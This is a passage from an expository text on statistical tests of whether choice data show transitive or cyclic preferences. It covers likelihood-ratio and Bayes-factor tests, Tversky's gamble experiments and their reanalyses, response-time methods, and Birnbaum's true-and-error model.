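In one experiment, participants chose between phone plans for a customer whose data usage they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of charges, and one plan was always cheaper overall, so each question had a right answer. Each participant made 50 choices, including some repeated questions. When one plan was better or nearly better on every feature, participants contradicted their earlier answer about 5% of the time. For the pairs of plans with the lowest ratios, the rate was more than four times as high, and participants also made more mistakes, took longer and felt less certain. These patterns remained when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost, so smaller cost differences between the harder pairs don't fully explain them.

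Differing tastes cannot explain this result, because Shubatt and Yang compared each person's answer with their earlier answer to the same question. They also assigned the questions at random, so careless participants did not systematically get the harder ones. Changes of taste are also unlikely to explain the result when the task is to find the cheaper plan. The pattern was similar for choices between payments on different dates. For lotteries, the contradiction rate rose from 16% for the easiest pairs to nearly 30% for the hardest. Those two tasks have no objectively right answer, so some of the contradictions could be changes of mind.

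The comparison difficulty that Shubatt and Yang measure behaves like a distance, so researchers cannot tell it apart from differing tastes using pooled choice proportions for sets of up to five options. Researchers can detect this difficulty by asking the same person the same question twice, preferably a question with a known right answer.

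## Testing whether a violation exceeds sampling noise

Observed choice proportions are only estimates of the underlying probabilities, so they can violate a condition that the probabilities satisfy. Counting cycles, as many researchers have done, is a poor way to measure intransitivity because chance alone produces so many. If a rater is evenly split on all three pairs in a triple, the majorities of their answers form a cycle one time in four. This rate is the same with 3 answers per pair as with 3,001, because each majority is still equally likely to go either way. Ten options make 120 triples, so a rater who tosses a coin for every answer will produce 30 cyclic triples on average.

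The number of cyclic triples is also a bad measure of how far preferences are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine 102 options numbered from 0 to 101, where the higher number wins every comparison except one. If the exception is that 0 beats 2, there is one cyclic triple, but if 0 beats 101 instead, there are 100, because every option in between forms a cycle with those two. In both cases, reversing a single preference would restore the ranking.

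Some researchers compare the count with what chance would produce. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* criticises two versions of this approach. In the first, the researcher rejects transitivity only if sets of answers are intransitive more often than random answers would be. With five options, 904 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers contain a cycle, so a rater could answer intransitively in 88% of passes and still count as transitive.

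In the second version, the researcher predicts a particular cycle and checks whether it is more common than its reverse. This test assumes that errors alone would produce both cycles equally often, which is not always true. The earlier rater, who firmly ranks ABC but slips 10% of the time on each question, gives the forward cycle in 8.1% of passes and the reverse cycle in only 0.9%, because the forward cycle takes one slip and the reverse takes two.

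The size of the violations matters as well as their number. Regenwetter and colleagues explain this with ten coins, each tossed 20 times. If every coin lands heads 9 or 11 times, all ten deviate from an even split, but there is no reason to think that any of them is biased. If one coin lands heads all 20 times, there is a very good reason, whatever the other nine do. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Tversky's data on choices among five gambles. One participant violated six triangle inequalities with a p-value of 0.34, and another violated only one with a p-value of 0.20. (The p-value is the probability that noise would produce a deviation at least this large if the condition held.)

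### The boundary problem

A likelihood-ratio test takes the size of the violations into account. The researcher calculates how probable the data would be if the true choice probabilities equalled the observed proportions, and then how probable they would be under the best-fitting choice probabilities that satisfy the condition. The test statistic is twice the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the observed proportions already satisfy the condition, the statistic is zero. Otherwise the researcher needs to know how large a statistic sampling noise alone would produce.

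When a hypothesis fixes one probability exactly, such as P(A over B) = ½, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. But WST and the triangle inequality only require the probabilities to stay on one side of a boundary. Suppose the hypothesis is that P(A over B) is at most ½, and the true value is exactly ½. The statistic is then zero in the half of samples that fall on the permitted side, and follows the chi-square distribution in the other half. The 5% cut-off is therefore 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84.

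Boundaries can also meet at a corner. Suppose two perpendicular boundaries divide a plane into four quadrants, only one of which is permitted, and the true probabilities lie at the corner where the boundaries meet. Sampling noise moves the observed point away from the corner in a random direction. A quarter of the time, the point lands in the permitted quadrant and the statistic is zero. Half of the time, it lands in one of the two neighbouring quadrants. The nearest permitted point is then straight across one boundary, so only the error in that direction counts, and the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The rest of the time, the point lands in the opposite quadrant and the nearest permitted point is the corner. The errors in both directions then count, so the chi-square distribution has two degrees of freedom.

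The three distributions therefore have weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. If the permitted area has a sharper corner, such as a 60-degree wedge, the weights become 1/6, ½ and 1/3, so a perfect fit is less likely and large statistics are more common. Statisticians call such a mixture a chi-bar-square distribution.

In *Statistical issues in measurement*, Iverson and Falmagne (1985) showed how to test axioms about choice probabilities with likelihood methods. For weak stochastic transitivity, they derived the most conservative mixture of chi-squared distributions to test against, and under it only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Davis-Stober (2009) published a method for calculating the mixture's weights from the shape of the permitted region around the best-fitting point. Regenwetter and colleagues used this method to test whether choices fit a mixture of rankings.

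The weights help explain the two p-values from Tversky's data. The participant with one violation had a statistic of 0.71, and the best-fitting point was on a flat face, so noise would have left the data inside the permitted region half the time. The participant with six violations had a larger statistic, 1.52, but the best-fitting point was at a sharp corner, so noise would have left the data inside the region only 8% of the time and would often have produced a statistic larger than 1.52.

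Researchers should also test all the inequalities together. If a rater is evenly split on ten pairs and a researcher tests each pair separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, keeps that chance to at most 5% but makes real violations much harder to detect. Testing a single cycle isn't enough either, because five options allow 20 possible three-way cycles and WST prohibits all of them.

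### The two advisors with 30 answers per pair

Jim's advisor continued the cycle in 20 of her 30 answers on each pair. To remove the majority cycle while changing the probabilities as little as possible, we can lower one of them from 2/3 to ½ and leave the other two alone. Only that pair then contributes to the statistic:

2 × [20 · ln((2/3) / (1/2)) + 10 · ln((1/3) / (1/2))] = 2 × (5.75 − 4.05) = 3.40.

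The best-fitting point is on a flat face, so the half-and-half mixture applies. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.40 about 6.5% of the time, and the p-value is half of that, about 0.03. This large-sample approximation slightly overstates the evidence. In the worst case that WST allows, one pair is evenly split and the advisor is certain about the other two. A cycle at least this strong then appears whenever 30 fair coin tosses produce 20 or more heads, and the probability of that is 0.049. Both calculations assume that all 90 answers are independent.

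A three-way cycle is therefore only as statistically significant as its closest majority. If the advisor's choices had followed the cycle 30, 30 and 16 times out of 30, the p-value against WST would be 0.36, even though two of the three majorities would be unanimous.

Jim's data fit the mixture of rankings perfectly, because the observed cycle sum is exactly 2, so the statistic is zero. The same 90 answers are significant evidence against a single ranking with an error rate below one half on each pair, but they are no evidence against a ranking that changes.

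Suppose that Bob's advisor also answered 30 times on each pair, and that the proportions were again 90%, 90% and 70%. These answers fit WST, but their cycle sum of 2.1 is slightly above 2, the maximum for a mixture of rankings. The best-fitting mixture has probabilities of about 87%, 87% and 75%, which gives a statistic of 0.74 and a p-value of 0.19, so a mixture of rankings could easily have produced these answers. With the same proportions, the excess would become significant at the 5% level at about 110 answers per pair.

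Regenwetter and colleagues estimated how often their test of the mixture model would detect a real violation. They picked 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the linear ordering polytope for five options and simulated 20 answers per pair from each set. The test rejected the mixture model in 76.6% of cases. That is good power on average, but many of these sets must be much further from the polytope than the choice probabilities of a rater like Bob's advisor, whose small violation would be harder to detect.

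Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 sets of pooled data from earlier studies. Twelve were outside the polytope, four of them significantly so, which they point out is within the test's 5% allowance for false rejections. But the false rejection rate reaches 5% only when the true probabilities are on the polytope's boundary. It is close to zero for pools well inside the polytope, so four rejections could still be more than chance would produce.

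### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for or against a condition, whereas a p-value can only provide evidence against it. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson developed a Bayesian approach to testing axioms of choice, including WST and SST. *Multinomial Models with Linear Inequality Constraints* (Heck and Davis-Stober, 2018) describes a simple way to calculate the Bayes factor. The researcher treats all possible choice probabilities as equally likely and finds the share of them that satisfies the condition, then updates on the data and finds the share again. The second share divided by the first is the Bayes factor for the condition relative to a model that places no restrictions on the choice probabilities.

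For three options, WST starts with a share of 75%. The answers from Jim's advisor reduce that share to about 10%, which gives a Bayes factor of 0.14, or about 7 to 1 against WST. The table compares this with the other results for the two advisors.

| | Jim's advisor | Bob's advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that continue the cycle, out of 30 per pair | 20, 20, 20 | 27, 27, 9 |
| WST: likelihood-ratio statistic | 3.40 (p = 0.03) | 0 (perfect fit) |
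| WST: Bayes factor | 0.14 | 1.31 |
| Mixture of rankings: likelihood-ratio statistic | 0 (perfect fit) | 0.74 (p = 0.19) |
| Mixture of rankings: Bayes factor | 0.87 | 0.43 |

The data from Jim's advisor fit the mixture of rankings perfectly in the likelihood-ratio test, but the Bayes factor is slightly below 1. Her observed proportions are exactly on the boundary of the permitted region, so her true probabilities could almost as easily be outside it as inside. A perfect fit in a likelihood-ratio test therefore may not be evidence for the model.

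The share after updating can't exceed 100%, which limits the possible evidence for a condition. With three options, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1.33 for WST or 1.5 for the mixture of rankings, even with millions of answers. With five options the limits are about 8.5 and 20, because each condition permits a much smaller share of the possible probabilities. An experimenter who hopes to find support for transitivity should therefore use more than three options. All these figures assume that every choice probability is equally likely at the start. A researcher who expected raters to be nearly certain of most answers would get different figures.

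In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) used Bayes factors to reanalyse *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues. Each of its 30 participants had chosen 20 times between every pair of five lotteries. Kalenscher's team had devised an index of intransitivity and classified anyone who scored above 0.3 as intransitive. Participant 5 had an index of 0.30, right at the threshold, but Bayes factors below 0.001 for both WST and the mixture of rankings. Participant 24 had a higher index, 0.42, but Bayes factors of 11.21 in favour of the mixture of rankings and 1.44 in favour of WST. The index therefore ranked the two participants the wrong way round. Brown and colleagues could not identify a best model for nine of the 30 participants, even with 200 answers from each.

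A computer can estimate a Bayes factor by drawing many random sets of choice probabilities, before and after updating on the data, and counting how many in each group satisfy the condition. This is easy for the mixture model with up to five options, but with more options the list of inequalities to check soon becomes unmanageable. A related model that allows ties has 75,834 inequalities even with five options. Heck and Davis-Stober therefore also provide methods that work from the permitted preference patterns, such as rankings, and do not need a list of inequalities.

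Gibbs sampling draws choice probabilities from the region the triangle inequality permits, changing one probability at a time and keeping the others fixed. For example, if P(A over B) is 0.7 and P(B over C) is 0.6, the inequality allows P(C over A) to be anything from 0 to 0.7. The sampler draws a new value from that range, favouring values that fit the data, and moves on to the next pair. Every draw satisfies the inequality, so the sampler doesn't spend time generating probabilities it would have to discard.

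### Pools in which each rater answers several questions

One person's answers to different questions are usually correlated. For example, someone who loves KitKat will tend to choose it over both M&M's and Fruit Snacks. A test that ignores these correlations can give the wrong result.

Suppose that 30 people with fixed rankings each answer all three questions about A, B and C without error. The observed proportions are a mixture of rankings, so their cycle sum cannot exceed 2, even by chance. A sum of 2.1 would prove that somebody made an error or has no fixed ranking. Now suppose that 90 different people from Condorcet's population answer one question each, with 30 people on each pair. The observed sum will exceed 2 in nearly half of all samples, and a sum of 2.1 would be unremarkable.

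Si provides a test for pooled data that allows for such correlations and for experiments in which each rater sees only a randomly assigned subset of the pairs. The null hypothesis is that the pooled probabilities fit a model such as the heterogeneity model. The test statistic is the distance between the observed proportions and the nearest probabilities that fit the model.

Statisticians normally use the bootstrap to estimate how large a distance noise would create. It draws new samples at random from the original data and recalculates the statistic for each one. Drawing whole raters instead of single answers preserves the correlations among each rater's answers. But the ordinary bootstrap fails at a boundary. Suppose again that P(A over B) may be at most ½ and its true value is exactly ½. Nearly all the new samples will have a distance of zero if the original sample happens to fall well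 inside the permitted region, and a positive distance if it falls well outside. The noise estimate therefore depends on which side of the boundary the original sample fell, and a larger sample doesn't fix this.

Si avoids this with the numerical delta method of Hong and Li. The program magnifies the random errors from the bootstrap, adds them to the observed proportions, measures how much the distance to the permitted region changes, and divides that change by the magnification factor. The magnified errors are large enough that it hardly matters whether the original sample fell just inside or just outside the boundary, but small enough to reflect the shape of the region nearby. In large samples, the false rejection rate does not exceed the chosen level, whether the true probabilities are inside the region, on a face or at a corner.

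### Testing for transitivity instead of against it

A test can fail to reject WST because there are too few data, so failing to reject it is not evidence that it holds. Suppose a researcher asks each of three questions four times, and the rater gives the cyclic answer every time. If the rater were equally likely to choose either option in a pair, all four answers would favor a given option with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. So by the exact calculation used for Jim's advisor, even this perfectly cyclic rater's violation of WST would not be significant at the 5% level.

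To find positive evidence of transitivity, a researcher has to reverse the test and try to reject the hypothesis that WST fails. Masaki Toyoda proposes such a test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. It measures how much the data would have to change to contain a majority cycle, with ties allowed. If x is the observed share of answers that favour one option, and there are n answers on each pair, then moving that share to an even split has a cost of

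D(x) = 2n · [x · ln(2x) + (1 − x) · ln(2(1 − x))].

For each set of three options, the test compares two sums of D over the answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The sum for a forward cycle includes the answers whose share is below one half, because those shares have to rise. The sum for a reverse cycle includes the answers whose share is above one half. The smaller sum is the result for that triple, and the smallest result among all triples is the test statistic. If it exceeds 4.23, the researcher can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that WST fails.

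Bob's advisor passes this test. A forward cycle would require the alumni center's 21 wins over the coffee shop to fall to 15, which gives a value of 4.94. A reverse cycle would require two shares of 90% to fall to 50%, which gives 44.2. The statistic is the smaller value, 4.94. It is above the threshold of 4.23, so 30 answers per pair are enough to support the claim that this advisor's choices satisfy WST. The statistic for Jim's advisor is zero because her answers already contain a cycle.

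The critical value of 4.23 comes from the case where WST is hardest to distinguish from its failure, when C always beats A but the other two pairs are evenly split. Two boundaries meet there at a right angle, so the mixture weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the mixture exceeds 4.23 in 5% of samples. Toyoda proves that the same critical value works for any number of options. Extra triples can only lower the smallest loss of fit, which makes it harder to reject the hypothesis that WST fails, so the worst case is still the one with three options.

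This protection against false positives means the test needs many answers when preferences are weak. If the better option wins exactly 65% of the answers on every pair, the statistic exceeds 4.23 once there are 47 answers per pair. If it wins exactly 55%, this takes 423 answers per pair.

Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier published an earlier test of the same hypothesis in 2021. Their procedure runs a series of binomial tests on individual pairs as the data arrive. Its guarantee holds only if every choice probability differs from one half by more than a margin the researcher sets in advance. Toyoda compared the two tests by simulation, with this margin set at 0.04. When two pairs were exactly tied, the false positive rate of Toyoda's test stayed near 5%. The earlier test's rate was well above 5% and rose with the number of answers. This is probably because the earlier test has to pick a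 winner in each tied pair and does so at random, and three of the four possible combinations of winners look transitive. When WST failed more clearly, with probabilities of 0.6 around the cycle, neither test gave a false positive in 2,000 simulations.

The earlier test usually detected transitivity more often than Toyoda's when preferences were weak, with every better option winning 55% of the time. At 65%, Toyoda's test reached high power with fewer answers, especially with 15 options. The choice therefore depends on whether the researcher can rule out near-ties in advance, which is difficult when the raters' preferences are unknown. Toyoda's test also requires independent answers and the same number of answers on every pair, so it does not yet cover datasets in which some pairs have few labels or none.

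## Experiments on whether individuals have cyclic preferences

Psychologists have usually tested whether anyone has cyclic preferences by starting with a decision rule that can produce them and then building options on which the rule does produce a cycle. Tversky's employer, who hires on experience unless the gap in IQ is large, follows such a rule, which Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the rater compares one attribute first and turns to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice, and a semiorder because small differences count as ties.

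For his main experiment, Tversky built five gambles that pay a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose a rater takes the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than 2/24. This rater chooses gamble a over c and c over e for the larger prize, but e over a because its chance of winning is 4/24 higher. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, calculate that five of the ten possible triples of gambles form a cycle for this rater, and three do if the threshold is one step lower or higher. A rater who notices every difference in the chances ranks the gambles by chance of winning, and one who notices none ranks them by prize, so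 neither has a cycle.

The rater may also ignore small differences in the prize. Guo (2018), in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, gives the example of someone who ignores differences of less than 3.5/24 in the chance of winning and less than $0.35 in the prize. This person is indifferent between neighbouring gambles but prefers a to c, c to e and e to a.

A rater can have cyclic preferences without ignoring any information. Cycles are impossible if the rater gives each gamble an overall value and compares those values, but they can arise if the rater compares the gambles one attribute at a time, weighing how much better the prize is against how much worse the odds are. Suppose a gap of k steps counts for 2.5 × k in the prize and k × k in the odds. At two steps, the prize gap counts for 5 and the odds gap for 4, so the rater prefers the gamble with the better prize. At four steps,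 the gaps count for 10 and 16, so the rater prefers the gamble with the better odds. The rater therefore again prefers a to c, c to e and e to a.

Tversky proved that when people compare options attribute by attribute, and the options differ on three or more attributes, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in direct proportion to its size. With two attributes, differences need only count in the same way on both, apart from a change of unit. He thought people would often compare options this way because it is easier to judge the difference between two prizes than to combine a prize and a probability into one value. He also expected the way options are presented to affect how people compare them. Voters who hear each candidate give a full speech are more likely to judge each one as a whole, while voters who hear the candidates debate one issue at a time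 are more likely to compare them issue by issue.

### Tversky's gambles and job applicants

In a preliminary session, 18 Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually preferred e to a. If all 18 had tossed a coin for every answer, about three of them (16%) would have met this criterion.

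The eight students then came back once a week for five weeks. In each session they chose between the gambles in all ten pairs four times, so each student gave 20 answers per pair. Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the students could not calculate the average winnings. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

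Six of the eight participants had majority cycles in their answers, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky's test rejected WST for five of them. One participant described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind, which was to choose the higher payoff when the gambles are close and the higher probability when they are far apart. When asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." All eight were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

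Tversky selected the eight participants using answers separate from the main data, so the selection could not have created false cycles in that data. But it makes them a poor sample for estimating how common cycles are. He said he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur and under what conditions, not whether human preferences are transitive in general.

Small changes to the gambles greatly reduced the number of students who met the criterion. Tversky gave another 36 students a version of the preliminary test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met the criterion for the original set, but only six did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning, and only eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. If the students had chosen by tossing a coin, about six would have met the criterion in each set, so only the original gambles gave clear evidence of the pattern.

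In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 who tended to ignore small differences in ability, and designed a new set of five applicants for each of them, based on how large a difference that person ignored. With only three answers per pair, chance alone produces many cycles, so he compared the results with each model's predictions. Majority cycles appeared in 31% of triples, compared with 20% expected under the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy WST and 30% expected under the lexicographic semiorder. Some participants denied that their choices could be intransitive and asked to see the record.

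### Reanalyses of the eight participants

Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's test in 1985, which left only one significant violation of WST, but their correction had little influence. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

Ranyard and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer and more accurate methods. The table gives their p-values, along with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor below 1 is evidence against the condition.

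| Participant | WST: p-value | WST: Bayes factor | Mixture of rankings: p-value | Mixture of rankings: Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 16.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 6.67 | 1.00 | 18.24 |

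The newer test rejects weak stochastic transitivity for three participants instead of one. The mixture of rankings fits better. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only participant 3 clearly violated it, while participant 6 was borderline. They suggest that even participant 3's violation could be a false positive, because Tversky had picked the eight participants from a group of 18 for their apparent tendency to form cycles.

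The Bayesian results are less favourable to transitivity. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models in 2005 and concluded that Tversky had been right. Regenwetter and colleagues objected that the comparison left out the mixture of rankings. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014) tested both WST and the mixture of rankings in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*. According to Ranyard and colleagues, the tests gave strong evidence against WST for six of Tversky's participants and against the mixture of rankings for three.

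Participants 2, 4 and 5 therefore resemble Jim's advisor, whose choices form a cycle that changes of mind could explain. Changes of mind are a poor explanation for the choices of participants 1, 3 and 6. For example, participant 3 chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 80% of the time, and e over a 75% of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in which all three majorities are larger than two to one.

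Even these choices don't strictly prove that a preference is cyclic. The largest cycle sum among the eight is 2.35, and a person whose ranking changes and who also finds some pairs hard to compare can reach 2.5. But that explanation works only if the changes and the hard pairs combine in a particular way, whereas Tversky predicted the direction of the cycles in advance from a simple rule. Cyclic preferences are therefore the more natural explanation for participants 3 and 6.

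The participants probably did not follow the lexicographic semiorder exactly, however. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a simplified version of Tversky's attribute-by-attribute model. In this model, the preference for the larger prize weakens steadily as the gambles get further apart, and a logistic curve converts it into a choice probability. The 2024 paper compares this smooth model with a threshold rule that allows for random error. For participant 1, the chances of choosing the larger prize are:

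| Distance between the gambles | Observed average | Smooth model | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 steps | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 3 steps | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 4 steps | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The smooth model fits significantly better for five of the six participants with majority cycles. These students seem to have weighed the odds against the prize in every pair, but given disproportionately large weight to large differences in the odds.

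### Participants nobody had screened

Regenwetter and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates at the University of Illinois. The first set of gambles was Tversky's, with prizes converted to 2007 dollars. In the second set, every gamble had average winnings of $8.80, which should have made the choices harder. The prizes in the third set were gift certificates for things like 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches, and each participant's favourite prizes had the lowest chances of winning. Each participant chose 20 times between each pair in each set, with other gambles in between, and made 818 choices in total.

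There were 54 data sets, one for each combination of person and gamble set. Only two differed significantly from what a mixture of rankings allows, no more than chance could produce in 54 tests at the 5% level. The test had good average power, so strong violations cannot have been common.

Both violations came from Respondent 16, and both had p-values below 0.01, so chance is a less convincing explanation for this participant than it would seem from the overall count. But the preferences behind these choices need not be cyclic. Ranyard and colleagues report that WST fit the choices all 18 participants made among Tversky's gambles. Respondent 16 may therefore be like Bob's advisor, who perhaps just finds some pairs harder to compare.

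Regenwetter and colleagues found only two earlier studies that had tested individuals many times without selecting them for cycles. One found no significant violations of the mixture-of-rankings model among five people, and the other found four among 12 birds. Regenwetter and colleagues also tested 107 pooled data sets, but these provide little evidence about individuals.

Data that fit a transitive model may also fit a model that allows cycles. Guo tested 26 models on Tversky's data, two of the Illinois gamble sets and another experiment. The mixture of rankings fit most participants fairly well, but so did mixtures of lexicographic semiorders, which can contain cycles. So failing to reject transitivity in such experiments is not good evidence that a person's preferences are transitive.

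### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use how long each choice takes as further evidence. People usually answer easy questions faster and more accurately than hard ones, so their mistakes tend to be slow. Someone who prefers x to y should therefore choose x more often than y, both overall and among their fast answers.

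Their method counts how often a person chose each option within a given time limit. They infer that the person prefers x to y if x was chosen at least as often as y within every possible limit, and more often within some. If someone chooses x 12 times and y 8 times, but y leads by 4 to 2 among choices made within one second, they draw no conclusion about which option the person prefers. A cycle counts as genuine only if they can infer every preference in it this way.

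This also rules out many changes of mind as an explanation for cycles. If stronger preferences always produce faster answers and x leads y at every time limit, x has at least as many answers as y above every level of strength, so the average strength of preference favours x. But if a person has a utility for each option at every moment, the gaps A − B, B − C and C − A always add up to zero. Their averages over time do too, so they can't all be positive. If the method finds that all three averages favour a cycle, changing utilities cannot explain it.

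Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on gambles with a single prize. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people chose from each of 20 pairs 12 times in each of four conditions, which differed in display and time limit. The second was the brain-imaging study by Kalenscher's team. The method can test a loop of three or more gambles only if it establishes the preference on every pair in the loop.

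| | Davis-Stober and colleagues' experiment | Kalenscher and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Average share of loops the method could judge | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Average share of judged loops that were cyclic | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Range across participants | 2.3% to 40.0% | 0% to 50.0% |
| Average share of WST violations that the method confirmed | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The remaining WST violations could be noise or cyclic preferences. The percentages of cyclic loops are shares of loops, not of people, and many loops overlap. In the first experiment, every participant whose loops could be classified had at least one cyclic loop, so by this measure none of them was completely transitive.

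Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the cycles they identify. This is too strong, because their proof assumes that the researcher knows the exact choice probabilities and response-time distributions, and these experiments give only estimates. One of their examples of a genuine cycle is a participant who made the three choices in the cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time, with about 20 answers on each pair. Someone tossing a fair coin 20 times would get at least 12 heads, or 60%, about a quarter of the time. Some of the cycles could therefore be sampling noise, though probably not all of them.

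The method also depends on the assumption that people answer faster when their preferences are stronger. Suppose Jim's advisor takes just as long to answer when the two places are almost equally far away as when their distances are very different. Two thirds of her answers would then follow the cycle at every time limit, and we would wrongly conclude that her preferences are cyclic, although she has a ranking every day. There is good evidence that people generally answer more slowly when they are close to indifferent, but a changing rule may not produce the same pattern as a changing strength of preference.

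### How common cyclic preferences are

The best estimates for individuals come from Tversky's gambles, because many researchers have used them. Ranyard and colleagues bring together his data and four replications, with about 90 people in all. In the studies with Bayes factors, the evidence was at least 3 to 1 against WST for more than 20% of participants and at least 3 to 1 against the mixture of rankings for about 25%. In the three studies with standard significance tests, only 9% of participants clearly violated the mixture of rankings, and another 16% had p-values that were low but mostly not significant.

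These counts don't show how many people have cyclic preferences. Some people who violate WST may be changing their minds, some who violate the mixture of rankings may find certain pairs especially hard to compare, and some results will pass a 3 to 1 threshold by chance. Researchers in two of the five studies also selected participants they expected to be intransitive. The smooth model provides better evidence. It gave the best account of about a fifth of all participants with a pattern that violated WST or the mixture of rankings, and for most of these people there was also strong evidence against the transitive models. A reasonable estimate is that between one in ten and one in five people have cyclic preferences among gambles like Tversky's.

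The pattern is stable for at least some of these people. Ranyard and colleagues predicted who would violate WST in the main data from choices made in a preliminary session, with different gambles or under time pressure. A model with cycles gave the best fit for about two thirds of the people they picked out. If the cycles had been sampling noise, the first set of choices would have predicted the second poorly.

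Other kinds of gambles can also produce cycles. Birnbaum designed gambles so that someone who always picked the option more likely to pay the higher amount would have cyclic preferences. He repeated questions within each session to separate errors from changes of mind, and found significant evidence that 7 of 22 people had cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

All these figures come from options that experimenters designed to produce cycles, so they probably overstate how common cycles are among ordinary options. Tversky noted that several earlier preference experiments, which did not use his gambles, had found no significant violations of WST. The Illinois experiment suggests that the kind of prize matters too. For each set of gambles, a participant's answers contained 200 triples, counting each of the 20 passes separately. On average, 22 were cyclic with Tversky's gambles and 23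 with the gambles of equal average value, but only 5 with the gift certificates. Random answers would have produced 50. Participants may have found it easier to choose consistently when the prizes were different things and they liked some much more than others.

The clearest cases of cyclic preferences involve a series of options in which one attribute gets slightly better at each step while another gets slightly worse. In Tversky's experiment, people repeatedly accepted slightly worse odds for a slightly larger prize, but refused the same trade when the steps were combined. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues often found the reverse. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, but then gave up the better odds for a much larger prize.

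## Separating errors, changes of mind and true cycles by repeating the questions

Most of the tests so far add up the answers to each question separately and check whether the totals fit some condition. Birnbaum argues that no test of this kind can settle whether preferences are transitive:

- Transitivity is about preferences that one person holds at one time.
- Choice proportions do not record which answers came from the same person in the same session.
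- Raters with rankings and raters with cycles can therefore produce the same proportions.
- So a test of proportions can pass raters whose preferences are cyclic and fail raters who have rankings.

Suppose half of a pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the reverse cycle. The pool then splits evenly on every pair. These proportions satisfy WST, MST, SST and the triangle inequality, and the Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly with equal scores. Nobody in the pool has a ranking, but the same proportions would result if everyone were indifferent. The cycle sum is three times the share of raters with the forward cycle, so any share between one third and two thirds satisfies the triangle inequality. However, any uneven split produces a majority cycle and so violates WST.

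Errors can have the opposite effect. Bob's advisor, for example, may violate the triangle inequality only because he makes more mistakes on one pair than on the others. Errors can also make a pool of raters violate WST even though each rater has a ranking. If nobody errs more than half the time, this can happen only when some raters err more than others on the same question. Suppose 60% of raters rank ABC and 40% rank CBA. The larger group errs 40% of the time when comparing A and C, and nobody makes any other mistakes. A beats B and B beats C, each with 60% of answers, but only 36% of answers favour A over C, which makes a majority cycle. If both groups erred 40% of the time on A and C, A would still beat C with 52%.

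### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum's solution is to ask each question at least twice in a short session. His true-and-error model assumes that a rater's underlying preferences stay the same during a session, though they may change between sessions. So if the rater gives two different answers to the same question in one session, one of them must be an error. The rater may have misread the question, forgotten which option seemed better or pressed the wrong button.

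Take a single question, A or B, that a rater answers twice in each of 100 sessions:

| First answer | Second answer | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 49 |
| A | B | 9 |
| B | A | 9 |
| B | B | 33 |

Let e be the probability of an error. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). They differ in 18 of the 100 sessions, so e is 0.10. (The equation also allows 0.90, but we assume that errors are less common than correct answers.) Now let p be the share of sessions in which the rater really prefers A. The rater chooses A in 58% of all answers, so 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.58, and p is 0.60. If the model is right, "A then B" and "B then A" should be equally common, which gives a way to test it.

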